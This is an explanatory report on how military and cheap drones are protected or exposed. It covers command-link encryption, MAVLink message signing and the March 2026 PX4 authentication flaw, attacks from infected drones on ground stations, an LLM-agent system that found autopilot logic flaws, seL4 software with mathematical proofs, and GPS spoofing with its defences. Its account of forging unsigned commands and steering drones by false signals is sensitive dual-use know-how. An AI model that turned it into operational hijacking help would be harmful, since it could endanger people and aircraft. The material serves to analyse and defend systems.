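Jamming can also leave a drone with weaker encryption. Many drones carry several radios, and Shelby lists "adversary-forced" changes among the reasons a drone switches between them. An attacker who can't break the main link may jam it until the drone moves to a backup with an older cipher or none at all.

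### How American and NATO forces protect large drones

In the United States, the NSA approves the cryptography for national security systems, a category that includes classified networks and weapons. Equipment that it certifies for classified traffic, traditionally known as Type 1, is often a separate module that encrypts commands as they pass from the computer to the radio. Technicians load the keys from a handheld device, and the crew can erase them quickly in an emergency. The NSA keeps some of the algorithms secret, but others, including AES, are public.

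The Common Data Link is the U.S. military's standard family of radio links for surveillance aircraft. It has a low-rate uplink for commands and a much faster return link for imagery. Because commands contain so little data, engineers can spread the uplink signal over a wide band to resist jamming.

NATO bases its standard for imagery links, STANAG 7085, on the same family. A second standard, STANAG 4586, gives drones and control stations from different countries a common set of messages. It defines five levels of access. The first level provides sensor data second-hand, and the second provides it directly from the aircraft. The third adds control of the sensors, the fourth adds control of the aircraft in flight, and the fifth adds launch and landing. An ally can therefore watch the video or point the camera without being able to fly the aircraft. The standard mostly leaves encryption to the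 underlying data link, so allies still need compatible equipment and the same keys.

Public documents describe how these links are supposed to work, but not what a particular aircraft carried on a particular day, so even experts have had to guess. Schneier stated in 2009 that the Predator's command channel had always been encrypted, but two years later he wrote only that he had "assumed" strong protection for drone command channels (Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*). In the Kuwait accident, a second Reaper station blocked an aircraft's link without taking control. That would be expected if the aircraft authenticates its commands, but also if it ignores messages addressed to another Reaper.

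### Why cheap drones often go without

Encrypting and authenticating commands takes little computing power. OcuSync uses AES-256 on consumer drones, and ordinary microchips can encrypt a command in far less time than the pilot takes to move the stick. Shelby argues that repeated authentication can use a significant part of the power a small device has for communications. That matters for a battery-powered sensor but probably not much for a quadcopter, whose motors use far more power than its radio.

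Managing the keys is harder. A unit that uses up dozens of FPV drones a day would have to load a key into each one, pair each drone with the right controller and assume the enemy will recover some of the wreckage. Soldiers must also account for NSA-certified equipment and keep it out of enemy hands, which is impractical when it is installed on a vehicle built to be destroyed. Many builders also use hobby parts whose designers wanted long range and a quick response and gave little thought to an enemy taking control.

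A successful hijacker gains one cheap drone for a few minutes, while a jammer can stop every nearby drone that uses the same band. A builder with little money can therefore reasonably spend it on resisting jamming first. This reasoning fails if thousands of drones share the same weakness or key, because an attacker who works out how to hijack one can then hijack the others.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

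On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive U.S. classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), an article in The Record. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

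Three days later, two American AI developers published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch that keeps the same algorithm can't remove them. The companies say the U.S. post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

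Early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), mistakenly connected the NSA's warning with a paper Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The two companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to that work, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also treats them as separate.

The available evidence points to public-key methods. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes guidance in which the NSA asks operators to record their algorithms for "key establishment, signatures, and certificates", which are mainly public-key tasks. The recommended remedy is further evidence, because the post-quantum standards replace public-key methods and would not fix a broken AES.

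It is less clear which public-key methods are affected. Valsorda infers from the algorithms the NSA singled out that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thinks RSA, an older method, and larger curves might be adequate for now. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one common 256-bit curve was broken, though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that may be far from practical. Garrett is cautious about inferences like Valsorda's because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't show that it is insecure.

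How vulnerable a military command link is depends largely on how its two ends get their keys. If technicians load shared keys by hand and the link uses AES, it doesn't rely on public-key methods in flight, and nothing announced so far appears to affect it. A link that uses elliptic curves to agree on a key at the start of each flight could be exposed. An attacker who recorded that exchange might later recover the key and read the traffic. To give orders, however, they would have to recover the key while the aircraft was still using it, and nobody has said publicly how long the attack takes. Signed software may be a better target, because a forged signature works for as long as devices trust the old key, which could be years.

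Matishak and Martin report that none of the algorithms singled out in the guidance is approved for U.S. national security systems, so American drones that follow the rules should not depend on them. Commercial drones bought for military use may well depend on them, and some allied systems may too.

The official reassurances apply less to armed forces than to the public, because a military drone's likely opponents include states with codebreaking agencies. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

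Replacing the affected methods will be slow. Products bought for U.S. national security systems from 1 January 2027 must use quantum-resistant algorithms, Otto reports, but aircraft already in service need upgrades. The NSA's steps include issuing new certificates, re-signing software and updating firmware, and some can't begin until others are finished. Completing them all will take months to years, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The NSA also advises operators to identify and monitor equipment that they can't update. If a drone has an old public key permanently fixed in its hardware, a full repair may require a new circuit board.

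## Open-source autopilots and MAVLink in low-cost military drones

PX4 and ArduPilot are free autopilot programs whose source code anyone can read, change and load onto a drone. Both run on inexpensive circuit boards and exchange messages with their control stations using the MAVLink protocol. Chris Anderson started ArduPilot as a hobby project in about 2007. Lorenz Meier created PX4 and MAVLink and now runs Auterion, a drone software company that sells to armed forces. The Dronecode Foundation, which looks after PX4 and MAVLink, reports in *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) that MAVLink has run on more than a million vehicles.

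The best-known military use of this software came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small FPV drones it had smuggled into Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases and identifies damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones flew on ArduPilot and quotes Anderson's reaction: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says ArduPilot let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. The security of the command link probably mattered little that day, because the defenders had only minutes to react. It matters more for drones that fly over the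 same front every day, because the enemy has months to study their signals.

### How many cheap drones the Pentagon is buying

The United States buys small attack drones through the Drone Dominance Program, a series of contests called Gauntlets in which soldiers fly competing models. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first contest. After the second, in September 2026, it planned to buy about 60,000 more from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The program aims to buy over 200,000 by 2027. Ukraine produces even more drones. One manufacturer, SkyFall, makes 123,000 a month, according to its British partner Skycutter, quoted in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

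S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets the rules for the second contest. It fixes the price at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for one meant for fighting in buildings and trenches, and projects orders of 30,000 of each. That comes to $240 million without munitions, a little less than six times the cost of the Reaper wrecked in Kuwait in 2020.

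It isn't clear how many of these drones use MAVLink. The request calls for a wireless command link, but suppliers can choose ordinary radio, a mobile phone network, a satellite or something else. It doesn't specify a message format or require encryption or authentication on the link. Its cybersecurity rules cover the computers where suppliers keep contract information. The flight tests put great weight on whether drones keep working under jamming and without satellite navigation. Programme officials have said they deliberately avoided overly prescriptive technical specifications, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The military may still check link security at another stage of the purchase.

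Some of the winners work with MAVLink. Neros and ORQA, which took the top two places in the close-quarters contest, were among 14 companies that met in July 2026 to build and test equipment using MAVLink-Military, a new extension of the format. ModalAI, which came fifth, sells an indoor FPV drone that runs PX4, though it may have entered a different model. But the chief technology officer of Neros said the company's payload interface can "encapsulate protocols like MAVLink", which suggests that the interface also has its own protocol. Many FPV drones run racing firmware such as Betaflight and receive the pilot's stick movements over a hobby radio link that uses a different format. So all 60,000 drones can't be assumed to use MAVLink. Some may use it only between parts on board, where an outsider with a radio can't reach it directly.

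MAVLink-Military could make MAVLink's security more important. According to the Dronecode Foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink-Military Working Group in Washington, D.C*, the early plans include messages for targeting and for arming and remotely controlling payloads. If the same message format steers an FPV drone and arms its fuze, an attacker who gets forged messages accepted could in principle fire the drone's weapon as well as steer it. The extension builds on MAVLink 2, so manufacturers can sign these messages, but the foundation's two announcements focus on making equipment from different companies work together and don't discuss signing.

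### How the autopilot carries out an order

An attacker who can change a drone's destination doesn't need to know how to fly it, because the autopilot does the flying. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, reconstructed how ArduPilot's version for multicopters turns an order into movement. It uses a chain of control loops, each of which works from the same simple quantity:

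error = target − measurement

The outermost loop compares the target position with the measured one 50 times a second and turns the error into a desired velocity. The next loop compares the desired velocity with the actual velocity 100 times a second and works out the acceleration needed. The autopilot converts this acceleration into a tilt angle, and the innermost loops adjust the tilt and the motors 400 times a second.

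If someone replaces an autopilot's target, its control loops still work correctly but take the drone to the wrong place. False sensor readings instead corrupt the measurements that the loops compare with the target. Konapalli and colleagues note that drone controllers typically assume both commands and sensor readings are trustworthy. The autopilot has to reject false commands when they arrive, before they reach the control loops.

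### How a MAVLink message is formed

A MAVLink message is a short string of bytes in a fixed order. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics*, a version 1 message begins with a start marker, the length of the content, a sequence number, two numbers that identify the sending system and the component within it, and a number for the message type. Up to 255 bytes of content follow, and then a checksum.

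Nothing in this layout proves who sent the message. The sender fills in its own identification numbers and can enter any it likes. The checksum detects damage from interference, but calculating it requires no secret, so a forger can produce the right one for any message. The sequence number only helps the receiver notice lost messages. An autopilot that relies on version 1 alone therefore can't tell whether a message came from its own station or a stranger's transmitter.

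MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* shows that version 2 has room for an optional 13-byte signature block. To use it, the drone and the station must both hold the same 32-byte secret key. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + content + checksum + link number + timestamp)

Here "+" means joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input gives a completely different result. The receiver checks the result as it would any authentication tag.

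The timestamp prevents replays because it must rise with every message on a link. It counts in steps of ten microseconds from the start of 2015.

A 48-bit signature has 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion. An attacker who tries 100 values a second on a single forged message, without repeating any, would need about 89,000 years to try them all and would find the right one after about 45,000 years on average. If the message changes with every try, wrong guesses don't rule out any values, so the average rises to about 89,000 years. The attacker would have a much better chance looking for a drone with signing switched off or for a leaked key.

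PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot stores its signing key in a file on a removable memory card, which anyone holding the drone can read. The station, the autopilot and any attached camera or computer that exchanges messages with them all share one key, so a valid signature doesn't show which device sent a message. A manufacturer or user may generate the key from a typed phrase, and a short phrase is far easier to guess than 32 random bytes.

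Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including the "heartbeat" that devices send to announce their presence. Signing also depends on a clock, which some drones set from satellite signals. In *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, Colton, Oracevic and Dilek studied this dependence and noted that there had been little research on MAVLink 2.0's security since its adoption in 2017.

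PX4 was slow to add message signing. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a forum user named John pointed out that a patch for it had been waiting since 2021. PX4 now includes the feature, but its *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that nobody has audited the implementation.

### The PX4 vulnerability of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 CISA, the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, warned that PX4 does not require authentication by default (CVE-2026-1579). CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) says that an attacker "with access to the MAVLink interface" could run arbitrary shell commands, which are instructions to the autopilot's operating system, without any cryptographic check. It lists the defence industry among the affected sectors.

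The official record, ICS-CERT's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 under the current scoring system and 9.8 under an older one, both of which count as critical. It credits the discovery to Dolev Aviv of Cyviation, an aviation security company, and reports no known exploitation at the time of publication. According to PX4's own guide to securing MAVLink, an attacker within range of an unsecured link can change flight settings, replace the mission, start or stop the motors, and end the flight, which is full "command" on the scale of compromise.

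How serious the problem is for a particular drone depends on who can reach its MAVLink interface. The score assumes that an attacker can reach it over a network without any special conditions, which fairly describes a drone with an open telemetry radio. If MAVLink travels inside a properly encrypted and authenticated radio link, the attacker must first break that link or compromise a device at either end. A fibre-optic cable also keeps the messages off the air. The record lists only a simulator build of PX4 version 1.16.0 as affected, but the weakness it describes is a default of the message format, so any real drone that leaves signing off and has no other protection shares it.

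DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* called the discovery a "serious cybersecurity wake-up call". PX4's developers regard the missing authentication as a default setting. In their guide, they call it "intentional for development and testing" and make the company that builds the finished drone responsible for securing the link. ArduPilot's security policy similarly treats the ground control station as trusted, because a legitimate station can switch off the motors in mid-air "as a matter of course". ArduPilot's developers therefore generally reject reports that a strange command from the station crashed a simulated drone, but they do want reports of unsigned messages that get past signing.

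The developers are right that the software works as designed, but a small manufacturer in a hurry may well ship whatever the default is, so the choice of default is a security decision. The weakness was already known in 2014, when *Vulnerability Analysis of the MAVLink Protocol* (Marty, 2014), a thesis at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, presented three attacks on MAVLink links that compromised confidentiality, integrity and availability.

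Updating PX4 won't secure a drone that has no key. Someone has to install keys on each drone and station before the drone first uses an untrusted link. Until then, anyone who can reach the drone can install their own key and lock out the owner, who then needs physical access to recover it. PX4 also has no automatic way to change keys, so someone has to replace leaked ones by hand.

### Infection from a drone to its control station

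Most research on MAVLink has been about attacks on the vehicle. In October 2026 the security researcher Nick Aleks presented work on attacks by an infected drone on the station that controls it. Aleks (2026) audited six widely used programs and software libraries that handle MAVLink on the ground or on companion computers, including QGroundControl and Mission Planner. He reported 14 findings and traced them all to one mistake about trust. Two of them let an attacker run any code on the operator's computer.

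A control station has to read whatever its drones send it, such as positions, settings and log files. If its software trusts this data and handles it carelessly, a malicious drone can use the data to attack the station. An intruder can then reach the station's mission files and the other drones it controls. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) notes that Aleks also considered direct attacks from one infected drone on others in its fleet, which already trust it to some extent.

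Neither signing nor encryption stops this kind of attack, because the infected drone holds a valid key. The station's software has to treat data from its own drones as potentially hostile. ArduPilot's policy advises caution when connecting to "vehicles of unknown provenance", which would include a drone captured from the enemy.

The way armed forces buy cheap drones increases the damage an attacker could do by taking over a ground station. The Pentagon's request calls for one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, or about 3,000 sets for 60,000 drones. The Pentagon also favours systems that let one person control several drones at once. An attacker who takes over a station could therefore gain a whole group of drones instead of one. However, the attacker must first infect a drone, and Aleks demonstrated software flaws but did not describe an attack in the field. Developers can fix such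 flaws with ordinary updates, provided that units install them.

### How AI agents found 105 flaws

Authentication blocks commands from outsiders, but it doesn't ensure that the autopilot responds correctly to genuine ones. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested those responses for logic flaws, using a group of AI agents built on large language models. A logic flaw makes the program do something its operator wouldn't expect, without crashing. Ordinary testing tools often miss these flaws because they watch for crashes.

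The system works in four steps:

1. A conventional program traces how each MAVLink command travels through the autopilot's code and stores the relevant pieces in a database.
2. An "auditor" agent reads those pieces and suggests what might go wrong.
3. A "tester" agent writes a test for each suggestion and runs it on a simulated drone.
4. A "log analyzer" agent reads the record of the flight and decides whether the predicted fault really happened.

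The first step proved important in a small trial with one known flaw. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it only the relevant code. When they provided the complete source files, GPT-5.4 and three other models all missed it. The two autopilots contain more than six million lines of code, so a model needs help deciding where to look.

The auditor suggested 428 possible flaws. The system set aside 235 because checking them required real hardware such as cameras or grippers. It tested the other 193, dismissed 46 and reported 147 as likely flaws. Two human experts then checked every report and rejected 40, a false-positive rate of 27 percent. Merging two pairs of duplicates left 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot.

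| Kind of flaw | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled input | 57 | ArduPilot accepts a negative delay and skips the wait |
| Conflicting internal records | 29 | PX4 reports that it has paused but flies on to the next waypoint |
| Departure from the MAVLink specification | 11 | PX4 also treats a setting for leaving a holding pattern as a heading |
| Safeguard not applied | 8 | PX4 can return "home" to a point inside a no-fly zone |

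When the operator orders a pause, one part of PX4 records the new state, but the navigation software may still be using the old waypoint. If so, the drone keeps going even though the screen shows it holding its position. In another case, the operator uploads a new no-fly zone across the route of a mission already on board. PX4 accepts the zone but doesn't reliably check the mission against it, so the drone can fly into the zone.

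Few of the flaws described would let an outsider hijack a drone. Most start with a command from the ground station, and an attacker who can send such commands already controls the drone and can order it somewhere else. The flaws are a bigger problem for people who rely on a pause order or a no-fly zone to limit what a drone does, because those limits may fail without any attack. An intruder could also exploit the flaws to cause harm that looks like an accident.

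The count is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. The system examined only command handling and mission logic, leaving out sensor drivers, low-level flight controls and false satellite signals. In a separate test on 50 flight logs, the log analyzer missed 6 of the 25 that contained a real fault, so some of the dismissed suggestions may have been correct. Konapalli and colleagues describe an older backlog in ArduPilot. Automated scans found 889 defects over four years, and 431 were still unresolved when the regular scans stopped in 2019. Such scans mostly detect memory errors and similar mistakes, and attackers may be unable to use many of them.

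### HACMS and software with a mathematical proof

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) for about five years from 2012. It aimed to rule out whole classes of software flaws, whereas testing finds them one at a time. Engineers in the programme rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Before the rebuild, a red team, a group of experts hired to attack the systems, had been able to take over the quadcopter.

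The engineers installed seL4, a very small kernel, on the helicopter's mission computer. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The engineers used seL4 to divide the computer into compartments and put ordinary, unproven software, including the camera's, in one of them. In 2015 they gave the red team control of that compartment, as if an attack on the camera had already succeeded, and about six weeks to extend the attack. The red team couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

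Researchers wrote an exact mathematical description of what the seL4 kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking each step, that its roughly 9,000 lines of code do exactly that. They also proved that a correctly configured kernel keeps compartments apart, so a program can't alter memory it has no right to use. These proofs assume that the processor works as documented, and they don't cover the camera software or the helicopter's decisions about where to fly. The red team's failure is good evidence that the engineers had put the system together properly, although another team with more time might have found a mistake outside the proven part.

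This design would help against several of the attacks described above. An intruder who broke into a drone's camera or radio software would be confined to that software, and a station built the same way could keep data from a suspicious drone away from its other functions. It wouldn't stop jamming, false satellite signals or orders signed with a stolen key. It also wouldn't have prevented PX4's failed pause, because separating programs doesn't stop one of them from using an old waypoint. To rule that out, someone would have to specify how a pause should work and then prove that the mission software follows the specification.

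Few drones use software that has been proven correct, mainly because the proofs take so much work. The original seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools, for a program several hundred times smaller than the code of PX4 and ArduPilot. Programmers also have to repair the proof when they change the code, and makers of cheap drones change their designs every few weeks. In its request, the Pentagon encourages suppliers to keep improving theirs between events.

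Hardware is another obstacle because seL4 needs a processor with a memory management unit, which enforces the boundaries between compartments, and many small autopilot boards use simpler chips without one. Manufacturers can adopt seL4 without repeating its proof, but they still have to divide their software into compartments and buy a more capable board. A $3,500 drone leaves little money for this, and the Gauntlet's published criteria don't include resistance to intrusion. DARPA has since funded another programme, PROVERS, to develop tools that let ordinary engineers maintain proofs as their software changes.

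## False satellite navigation signals

False satellite signals make a drone miscalculate its position, so it carries out its owner's genuine orders in the wrong place. Proven software and a signed command link don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't send the drone orders or break into its computer.

### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, works by timing radio signals. Each satellite orbits about 20,000 km up and broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver compares that time with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from directly overhead takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive, and a timing error of one millionth of a second makes the calculated distance wrong by 300 metres.

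No small drone carries a clock that stays accurate enough for this, so the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown alongside its three coordinates. Each satellite provides one equation:

measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, which is enough to solve for all four unknowns.

The calculated position depends on when the signals seem to arrive. If they all arrive late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its clock, and the calculated position doesn't change. But if an attacker imitates the satellites' signals and gives each a different, carefully chosen delay, the equations still have a consistent solution, at a false position.

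The false signal doesn't need to be very powerful, because it only has to be slightly "louder" than a satellite signal that has travelled more than 20,000 km, says Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert quoted by The Insider. A transmitter's signal arrives about 10,000 times stronger from 200 km away than it would from a satellite's height.

### Civil and military signals

GPS satellites send separate signals for civilians and armed forces. The basic civil signal, the C/A code, is neither encrypted nor authenticated (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019, *Tractor Beam*). The code is a published pattern of 1,023 bits that repeats every thousandth of a second. Because the pattern is public, any company can build a receiver, and an attacker knows what to imitate.

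The older military signal, the P(Y) code, uses a far longer pattern that the satellites encrypt with a secret key. Military receivers use the key to predict the pattern, which an attacker can't generate without it. M-code, the newer military signal, has more modern encryption and puts most of its power at the edges of the frequency band, away from the civil signal, so American forces can jam the civil signal in a war zone and keep using M-code. Receivers can also lock on to M-code directly, whereas many P(Y) receivers start with the civil signal, which gives an attacker a chance to interfere.

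Encryption doesn't prevent every deception. An attacker can pick up the encrypted signals and rebroadcast them a moment later without knowing the key. A receiver that accepts the copy calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own, so the attacker has little choice about the false position. A receiver may also switch to the civil signal when someone jams the military one. Some experts tried to explain Iran's claim that it used spoofing to capture an American drone in 2011 this way.

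Cheap drones mostly have to use civil signals. The U.S. government controls the keys and receivers for its military signals and has little reason to put them in a vehicle that will probably crash in enemy territory. In 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that signs the civil navigation message. The signatures make forged data easier to detect, but a genuine message that arrives late still has a valid signature.

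### How a false position becomes a false flight

A careful spoofer first sends a false signal that matches the true one, so the receiver detects no change. The spoofer then strengthens the false signal until the receiver follows it instead of the true one, and gradually shifts it to move the receiver's position estimate. A cruder attacker can skip the matching and overwhelm the receiver, which loses the satellite signals and may lock on to the false ones when it searches again.

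The autopilot does the rest, because its control loops trust the measured position. Suppose a drone is hovering at its target and the false signal moves its measured position 10 metres east. The autopilot sees an error of 10 metres and flies west until the error disappears. The drone is now 10 metres west of its target, but both the autopilot and the operator's map show it exactly where it should be. In general, once the autopilot has settled:

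true position = target position − false offset

The same thing happens when a drone is following a route. If its measured position is 5 km too far east, it will fly 5 km west of the planned route, with the same turns. This counts as "mislead" on the scale of compromise.

### The White Sands tests

A team from the University of Texas at Austin showed in 2012 that GPS spoofing works on a real aircraft. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security had invited researchers to test weaknesses in civil GPS at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. On 19 June, the team spoofed a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about five feet long and weighing about 10 pounds (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), the helicopter cost $80,000 and police forces used the same model.

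The helicopter hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals captured the helicopter's receiver at once. The team then introduced a false velocity, and the helicopter moved the opposite way to compensate.

The most dramatic result was a forced descent, even though the Hornet Mini ignored GPS height and measured its altitude with an altimeter. Its navigation software combined readings from several sensors and still used GPS for vertical speed. When the false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, the software raised its estimate of the height, and the autopilot made the helicopter descend. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground.

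One condition of the test favoured the spoofer. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012), which draws on the manufacturer's account, reports that the team had switched off the Hornet Mini's mode for flying without GPS. Shepard and colleagues write that the helicopter was in its "stock" configuration, with no special alterations. Both statements can be true if the mode was a setting users could turn off. Either way, the test shows what can happen to a drone that relies on civil GPS, but little about what happens to one that detects the spoofing and stops using GPS.

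### How much control a spoofer gains

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues set out the theory behind these tests in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. The receiver must follow the false signals, and the navigation software must accept the resulting positions. An attacker who doesn't mind setting off alarms can make the receiver follow the false signals by overpowering the true ones. Staying hidden requires matching the true signals closely at the drone's antenna, so the attacker must know fairly accurately where the drone is and how it is moving. This is much easier with a helicopter hovering at an agreed spot than with an enemy aircraft many kilometres away.

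To control a captured drone, the spoofer also has to correct its course. A drone normally detects when wind pushes it sideways and corrects for it, but after capture its measured position no longer follows its real movement. Shepard and colleagues found that the spoofer must continuously know the drone's true location to within metres, predict how the autopilot will react, and guess the drone's intended destination. They concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is."

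Noh and colleagues think the 2014 model was too simple. In its simulations the drone's direction kept changing, and the model left out the fail-safes that many drones use when GPS goes wrong. Kerns and colleagues had suggested avoiding detection by keeping the false path close to the planned one, but this leaves the attacker few directions in which to push the drone.

In experiments and simulations on four consumer drones, Noh and colleagues used false signals to move each drone in a chosen direction, with errors of under 3 degrees for the most accurate and under 20 degrees for the least. The fail-safes sometimes helped the attacker. Designers had built them for weak reception among tall buildings, so some drones waited for a signal to return and then followed it. The researchers wanted a way to lead hostile drones away from airports, and had government permission for the tests.

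A later paper, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tested drones made by DJI and Autel in a closed chamber, with equipment that let a person adjust the false signals in real time using a keyboard or joystick. The need for a person at the controls supports the 2012 team's conclusion. Steering a captured drone is possible but takes continuous attention to one drone whose behaviour the attacker has studied. A transmitter that broadcasts the same false signals across a whole region can't steer each passing drone this way.

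### Defences, and why a drone can't ignore satellites for long

The most natural defence is to compare GPS with inertial navigation, which no radio signal can falsify. If the GPS position is suddenly 200 km from the inertial estimate, the software can reject it and navigate without GPS. One of the drones that Noh and colleagues tested compared its GPS and inertial velocities several times a second and stopped using GPS after repeated disagreements.

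But inertial navigation gets worse with time. The drone measures its acceleration, adds it up to get speed, then adds up the speed to get distance, so a small constant error in acceleration grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½bt²

Here b is the accelerometer's constant error (bias) and t is the time. With a bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. An accelerometer with a twentieth of that bias would reduce the ten-minute error to 90 metres but cost far more. Gyroscope errors add to this. An error of just 0.06 degrees in the drone's estimated tilt makes a little of the pull of gravity register as sideways acceleration, which has the same effect as a bias of 0.01 m/s².

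A long-range drone may fly for several hours. It can limit the error in its estimated position by measuring its airspeed and compass heading, but neither measurement accounts for wind. A steady 5 m/s crosswind, if uncorrected, carries the drone 18 km sideways every hour. A cheap drone eventually needs an outside reference. The longer it has flown without one, the larger the correction it must accept, which makes a false position harder to recognise. A false signal that drifts slowly enough may stay within the expected error of the drone's own sensors.

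Other defences are based on checking the signal itself. A receiver can measure the total power in the band and raise an alarm if it's too high. Shepard and colleagues note that this catches a spoofer whose signal is much stronger than the satellites' signals, but usually not one whose signal is only slightly stronger. In the second case, the true signals are still present and distort the combined signal. The receiver can check for this distortion, but reflections from buildings and the ground cause similar effects, especially when the receiver is moving.

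A receiver with several antennas can detect spoofing more reliably by comparing the signals at each one. Real satellite signals come from many parts of the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction, usually near the horizon. The receiver can also almost eliminate its sensitivity in that direction. An array can typically block one fewer direction than it has antennas, so an enemy can respond by placing transmitters in several locations. Both sides in Ukraine fit such arrays to long-range drones, despite the added weight and cost.

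Terrain matching with a camera uses no radio signals and gives the drone the regular outside correction that inertial navigation needs. However, it works badly over water, in cloud or after snow has changed the landscape, and someone has to load suitable images before takeoff. A drone that combines cameras, inertial sensors and an antenna array is much harder to spoof than the Hornet Mini was.

### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace, 2026

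In 2026, false navigation signals became a diplomatic problem for NATO. Ukraine was attacking Russia's Baltic ports with explosive drones, and some of them ended up over Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland.

Lithuania blames a Russian build-up in Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) quotes Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, as saying in May 2026 that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three in early 2025, and could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km away. He didn't explain how the range was measured, and Russia denies interfering. *Europe must strengthen the resilience of its satellite navigation system* (2025), from Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications, gives slightly different counts, with at least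 five sources of interference in March 2025 and 31 by October. Most of the growth therefore came months before the run of drone incidents that began in March 2026.

The 450 km range also depends on altitude, because the horizon limits false GPS signals just as it limits drone video. By the same formula, adjusted for the slight bending of radio waves in the air, an aircraft 450 km from a transmitter on the ground has to be roughly 12 km up to receive its signal. Airliners fly about that high, so the range is plausible for them, but a drone at 500 metres would lose the signal after about 90 km.

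The most serious incident came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that the drones damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody. Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later, and the prime minister resigned soon after. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russia had deliberately diverted them using electronic warfare.

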